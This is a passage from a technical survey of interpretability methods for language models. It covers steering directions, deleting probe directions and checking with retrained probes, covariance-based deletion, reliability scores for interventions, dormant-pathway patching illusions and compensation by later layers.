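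The evidence is clearer that directions for reading and directions for steering need different maps between models. Gemma's mean differences, when transferred as steering directions, steered Llama and Qwen 62% to 81% as strongly as those models' own directions. Transferring the same vectors as if they were probes gave effects between −13% and 7%.

### How much of the Pythia result could come from the direction?

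Steering with the best probes in Sadeghi and Becker's family often had a weaker effect than steering with the mean difference, but it usually had some. Directions further towards the small-λ end hardly changed truthfulness. Xun's logistic probes might resemble those directions, since the classes were almost perfectly separable. When there are also fewer examples than units, a logistic probe with little penalty on its weights approaches the direction with the widest margin, which can be far from Δ. However, Sadeghi and Becker's results are for their own family, not for trained logistic probes. A probe direction can also steer very well, as the preference vector in Gemma-3-27B did.

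The mean difference doesn't always steer better than logistic probes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text, in Llama-3.1-8B. At the layer tested, the mean difference separated the cases best but scored only 0.156 on the measure of steering success, while an average of four logistic probes scored 0.530.

Sometimes no choice of direction helps. Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUC of about 0.94 near the end of the model's reasoning. The researchers then steered with probe directions, mean differences and vectors trained directly to make correct answers more likely, but none helped consistently. In the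 tests on attention heads, steering never corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the mean difference that corrected 5 also made 4 correct answers wrong. One possible reason is that the right move differs from puzzle to puzzle, so a fixed vector can't supply it, even if the model represents whether it is on the right track.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), mean differences had no effect at layers where the concept was present but not aligned with the model's output. A measure of that alignment predicted the strength of steering across 24 groups of concepts, with Spearman correlations from 0.72 to 0.87. The angle between a reading direction and a steering direction seems less useful for prediction. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20 between the two in four models, but concluded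 that the cosine doesn't predict how steerable a behaviour is.

To find out what happened in Pythia, researchers could repeat the experiment with the same models, checkpoints and layers, but steer with Δ and with w_λ for several values of λ, as well as with the original probe. They should compare edits that have equal side effects and keep the random directions as a control. They should also patch in the whole activation from a prompt with the opposite value of the variable, which doesn't require choosing a direction.

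| Patching the whole activation | Steering with the mean difference | Likely explanation of Xun's result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The probe's direction was a poor one for steering |
| Changes the answer | No effect | The answer depends on this activation, but not through one fixed shift, or the push was too small |
| No effect | No effect | The answer doesn't depend on this activation, or another pathway can replace it |

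Comparing checkpoints would also test whether the model learns to use the variable only after it becomes readable. That is the case if steering with the mean difference starts to work at about the same training step as the model's own answers improve. The probe's direction can't show this if it steers poorly throughout training.

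## When the intervention misleads: incomplete deletion and unused pathways

Deleting a direction, like steering along it, can mislead because the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction. If the output stays the same after the deletion, concluding that the network doesn't use the property assumes that the deletion removed the property from the activations.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this assumption by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion. The new probe nearly always did as well as the old one.

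### A second probe after the deletion

Jiang trained four-layer networks of five types on three tasks. The types included transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a design that updates a running state instead of using attention. In each task, the right answer at every position depends on the whole input so far:

- parity: whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones
- permutations: which of six possible orders three objects are in after a series of moves
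- brackets: how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10

For each combination of task and network, Jiang deleted the direction of a linear probe for the answer and trained a new probe at the same layer. For Mamba on parity, the old probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new one's was 0.988. For a transformer on brackets, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. Across 15 combinations with four random starts each, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's in 58 of the 60 cases.

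The effect on the networks' own answers varied much more. The deletion lowered a network's accuracy by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations, but by close to a third on brackets. The deletion measures only how much the later computation depends on one direction. The information was still there in both cases, so these results don't establish that the networks use the number of open brackets or that they don't use parity.

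Suppose a network stores two copies of a property y, which is +1 or −1, so that the activation is h = (y, y). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads the first number, and deleting its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. The network's accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first number, but doesn't change if they use the second.

### Using the covariance to choose the direction

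One deletion is enough in this example if the direction is (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). Deleting the component along (1, 1) turns (y, y) into (0, 0), and nothing can recover y from that.

Haufe and colleagues' covariance correction supplies this direction. If v is the probe's weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the direction to delete is

d = Σv.

If y is +1 or −1 equally often, every entry of Σ is 1, so Σ(1, 0) = (1, 1). The probes (0, 1) and (½, ½) predict y equally well and give the same d.

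To see why this works in general, note that any linear reader of the edited activations is equivalent to a reader w of the original ones with w·d = 0. The covariance between its output and the old probe's output is

Cov(w·h, v·h) = wᵀΣv = w·d = 0.

So no linear readout of the remaining activations correlates with the old probe. If v comes from a least-squares regression, Σv is also the covariance between the activations and y, even if the probe predicts y imperfectly, so the remaining linear readouts are uncorrelated with y as well. For a yes-or-no property, d points along the difference between the two class means, the direction that mean projection deletes. Once the class means are equal, a linear probe trained on log loss can't beat a constant guess, although a nonlinear probe still might.

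A property with K possible values needs at most K − 1 such directions. Jiang also tried deleting K − 1 directions at once, but new probes still recovered the answer because those directions, taken from the probe's weights, were the wrong ones.

### What a larger deletion costs

Jiang's remedy was INLP, which stopped when a new probe did no better than chance, or after it had removed 100 directions (256 in larger networks). The next table gives the accuracy lost as a share of the network's accuracy above chance. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are language models that Jiang trained further on the same tasks.

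| Task and network | Directions deleted (average) | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Chance | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.194 | 0.167 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| Parity, small transformer | 96 of 128 | 0.656 | 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, small Mamba | 72 of 128 | 0.512 | 0.5 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Brackets, small transformer | 100 of 128 | 0.314 | 0.091 | 0.932 | 0.586 |
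| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 of 768 | 0.538 | 0.5 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 of 768 | 0.635 | 0.5 | 0.886 | 0.013 |

On parity, deleting a single direction barely reduced performance, but a more complete deletion removed most of it, and Jiang concludes that the networks do depend on the information. The small losses from single-direction deletion were clearly misleading, but it is less clear how strongly the large losses support Jiang's conclusion.

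For parity and permutations, the tested layer was usually the network's last, and the property was the answer the network had learned to give. Only a normalisation step and a linear output step follow the last layer, so if no linear readout can recover the answer, the network can hardly give it. A large drop in performance in these cases mostly confirms that the deletion worked. The exception was a Mamba network in which 23 deletions reduced a new parity probe to 0.514 but did not hurt the network's performance. Parity presumably survived there in a nonlinear form that the normalisation step could turn into an answer.

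The bracket result is more informative, because Jiang deleted the directions after the transformer's first layer, with three layers left. Deleting 100 random directions does too much damage for a clear comparison. With 32 directions deleted, the loss was 0.829, compared with 0.038 for 32 random ones.

Even this may overstate how much the network depends on the count alone, because INLP can also delete other task features, as Kumar and colleagues showed. Jiang attributes the large number of deletions in the pretrained models to redundant storage, but the number also depends on how INLP chooses directions. Parity has only two values, so deleting the difference between the class means would have removed all the linear information in one step.

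The deletion in the pretrained models was also incomplete. Only 4 of their 16 runs reached chance before the limit, and new probes could still partly read parity in both models. Jiang therefore treats the losses of 0.71 and 0.89 as lower bounds on the effect of complete deletion. The deletions may also have removed other useful information, so these losses are not lower bounds on the effect of removing parity alone.

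Patching supports the conclusion that deleting a single direction missed something. In Mamba-130M, deleting the parity direction did not do clearly more damage than deleting a random direction at any layer. But when Jiang replaced the activation at one position in the second-to-last layer with the activation from another input, the patch recovered 97.5% of the difference in the logit of the other input's answer.

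### Two verdicts on counting brackets

Jiang's bracket result seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that their transformers don't use the number of open brackets for prediction, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Networks trained to count open brackets (Jiang) | Networks trained to predict the next bracket (Sharma) |
|---|---|---|
| Properties deleted | Number of open brackets | Number of open brackets; distance between brackets |
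| Layer | First of four | Last of two |
| New probe after deletion | Yes | None reported |
| Loss from probe directions | 0.83 of above-chance accuracy (32 of 128 directions) | 0.00 of accuracy on distant pairs (distance, 2 of 64 directions) |
| Loss from random directions | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The number of open brackets is the correct answer in one experiment but mostly irrelevant to the correct answer in the other. To close a bracket correctly there, the network needs the type of the most recent open bracket, out of 20 or more types, and the count doesn't help identify it.

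Jiang tested how much the training target matters by training two groups of networks on the same bracket strings. One group learned to output the number of open brackets, and the other learned to output the type of the most recent one. At the third layer, a probe for the type scored 0.961 on transformers trained to output the type but 0.543 on transformers trained to output the number, where guessing scores 0.5. Networks trained on the same text can therefore differ greatly in what is linearly decodable.

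The location of the deletion matters too. Sharma and colleagues deleted the directions from the final layer's activations, after attention had already found the matching bracket, so this deletion can't show whether attention used the count. When they removed the probe's directions from the vectors that determine attention, the attention weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions and by 0.89 with 32. They report no random control for this test, so some of the drop may come from removing so many dimensions.

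The random control also gave different results in the two experiments. In Sharma and colleagues' networks, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the probe's, at every size up to 32 of 64 directions. With 16 directions deleted, the losses were 0.63 for random directions and 0.32 for the probe's. The final layer has only 64 dimensions to distinguish at least 20 kinds of bracket, so deleting a random direction probably removes some information about the type. The difference in losses is good evidence that the output step depends less on the distance directions than on typical ones. But distance was barely readable, with a correlation of 0.35 and a negative R², so it is a poor example of a readable property that a network doesn't use.

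The two sets of results therefore don't conflict. The results on next-bracket prediction suggest that the final output step doesn't need the count. They don't establish that the network never uses it, partly because nobody checked that the count was gone. A better test would be to delete the count with a covariance-based method before the second layer's attention, and then train a new probe.

### Completeness and selectivity

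A good deletion removes the chosen property and leaves everything else unchanged. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) score interventions on both requirements. They train separate "validation" probes on other data and apply them to the edited activations.

Completeness is how close the probe's output comes to what a perfect edit would produce. For a deletion, a perfect edit gives each of the property's k values a probability of 1/k. Let δ be half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Then

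completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(probabilities after the edit, equal probabilities).

When an edit changes the property to another value, such as singular to plural, completeness is 1 − δ, where δ is measured from a probability of 1 for the new value.

Selectivity is how little the edit changes a different property:

selectivity = 1 − δ(probabilities before, probabilities after) / m,

where m is the largest change possible. This is not Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which concerns random labels. Canby and colleagues combine completeness C and selectivity S into a reliability score, the harmonic mean 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low.

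Suppose a validation probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after a deletion. Then δ is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probability for another yes-or-no property moves from 0.8 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. The reliability is 0.33, so high selectivity does little to make up for an incomplete deletion.

Canby and colleagues applied the scores to BERT's last layer. The target property was whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and the other property was the number of a distracting noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". These are the results for four of the six methods, each at its most reliable setting:

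| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Changes its value, with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes its value, with a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but moves the activation across each probe's boundary instead of onto it. AlterRep was the most reliable method in BERT's last three layers, while methods based on nonlinear probes did better in the first nine. In general, more reliable edits also changed BERT's choice of verb more.

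INLP's low completeness doesn't by itself confirm Jiang's finding, because the two tests measure different things. Jiang retrains the probe after the deletion, while Canby and colleagues keep theirs fixed. A fixed probe that assigns 90% probability to "plural" for every edited sentence gives a completeness of 0.2, even though its output no longer contains any information about the sentence. The opposite error can occur when h = (y, y). A fixed probe that uses only the first number can make the deletion look complete even though the second number still contains y.

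Canby and colleagues offer a similar explanation for INLP's low score. No real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so their probes never trained on anything like the edited activations. A retrained probe is therefore the better test of whether linear information remains. A fixed probe is also useful, because the network's later layers are fixed too and have never processed such activations either. Selectivity can miss damage, since an edit can leave the one property tested intact and still harm others.

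### Patching through a dormant pathway

Incomplete deletion can make a used property look unused. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a single direction can cause the opposite error.

Patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces only one component of an activation. If h_A comes from the donor input and h_B from the current one, the result is

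h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v.

This changes the output if two conditions hold: the inputs differ along v, and the output responds to a push along v. But v can meet each condition with a different part. Let

v = (n + r) / √2,

where n and r are perpendicular directions of length 1. The inputs differ along n, but the output doesn't depend on it. The output depends on r, but ordinary inputs hardly vary along it, so Makelov and colleagues call r dormant. Since r·h_A and r·h_B are about equal, the patch adds

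½ (n·h_A − n·h_B)(n + r).

The patch turns a difference along the disconnected direction n into a change along the dormant direction r. The n part of the patch has no effect, but the r part does, even though ordinary inputs don't produce that change.

Their toy network shows this. From an input x it computes three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₃ carries the input to the output, h₁ has no connection to the output, and h₂ is zero for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the donor's output, although the patch did not change h₃.

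Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 supply information about the names' positions, while layer 8's feed-forward block (the part that processes each token separately) contributes little. That block has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation can't affect its output.

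They trained one direction in this block, and another in the full activation after layer 8, to make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. The table gives the average reduction in the logit gap between the two names. A reduction of 100% would eliminate the gap, and a larger one reverses it.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit gap (%) | Answers that switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
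| Block: trained direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Block: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Block: whole hidden activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Layer: trained direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Layer: same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads can't read | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Layer: whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |

Replacing the block's whole activation moved the answer slightly away from the other name. If the block normally supplied the names' positions, this should have moved the answer towards that name. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, much as probes can succeed on untrained networks. The direction in the full activation passes both checks. There is also a structural reason to trust it more, since this activation contains everything that earlier layers have computed at that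 position, and no earlier signal at that position can bypass it.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the result in the feed-forward block an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the method for training such directions, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that Makelov and colleagues' main test, removing the disconnected part, can also rule out a genuine direction.

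Their example is the toy network's third hidden value, which everyone agrees carries the input and whose direction is (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect. Patching with only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so it keeps 20% of the original change.

That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss:

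| Direction | Output after patching | Without the disconnected part | Without it, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), genuine | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, dormant pathway | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The test still doesn't work on the toy network, because it favours the wrong direction before rescaling and can't tell the two directions apart afterwards. In a network with a single output, only one direction affects that output, so both patches reduce to the same patch. GPT-2's block has 768 dimensions that affect its output, so the test can distinguish directions there. Patching the block's whole activation doesn't depend on this test.

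Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is too small. Reducing the logit gap by 46.7% switched only 4.2% of answers, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a near tie of 50.5% against 49.5% can lose half its logit gap with no noticeable change in behaviour. But GPT-2's preference was usually far from a tie. The average gap of 3.5 corresponds to odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because three components with the same effect could switch the answer.

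Another objection concerns a second experiment, on recalling facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say such a direction may only reproduce the donor's answer and would probably not work for other facts. This is a fair criticism of the fact experiment, but the experiment with names was tested on new names and sentence templates.

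The deeper disagreement is over what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as a normal part of how networks represent information, since activations naturally vary in ways that later layers don't use. Makelov and colleagues accept that in the toy network, rotating the coordinates that describe the hidden values would swap the roles of the genuine and dormant directions. But in GPT-2, such a rotation would mix the activations of separate components.

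The two groups largely agree about where GPT-2 represents the positions of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching along their best directions switched about 70% of answers in the full activation after layer 8 and about 4% in the feed-forward block. A successful patch along a trained direction shows that a component can change the output, but a researcher also needs to patch the component's whole activation to show that it does so in ordinary runs.

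### Later layers that compensate

Even a complete deletion can have a small effect if later layers compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts. They deleted attention layers one at a time by replacing each layer's output with the same layer's output for other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the original answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so deleting a layer that contributed 1.0 to the answer's logit might lower that logit by only 0.3. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method of randomly switching off parts of a network during training that earlier researchers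 had suspected as the cause. A small effect from deletion therefore doesn't show that a layer contributes little in ordinary runs. To measure that contribution, a researcher has to hold the later layers' outputs fixed.

Layers also counteract each other in an intact network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the activations. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, whereas random vectors of the same dimension would typically be within 0.02 of zero. The correction grew or shrank with the previous layer's contribution, so deleting a layer probably also removes some of the correction that follows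 it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these corrections help explain why steering often has to be very strong.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing that place and checking that the model's answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this is weak support, because the layers where a form of patching located a fact did not predict the best layers to edit. Edits could work even in layers where the fact was apparently not stored. They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen place was necessary, or that another place would have worked less well. Makelov and colleagues offer the explanation that an edit can change the answer by activating a dormant pathway, which the model doesn't normally use to recall the fact. A common editing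 method makes a simple change to a feed-forward block's output weights, and they found that an intervention along one direction of the block's activation often has nearly the same effect. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the new answer gained less than 0.1% of the probability it could have gained.
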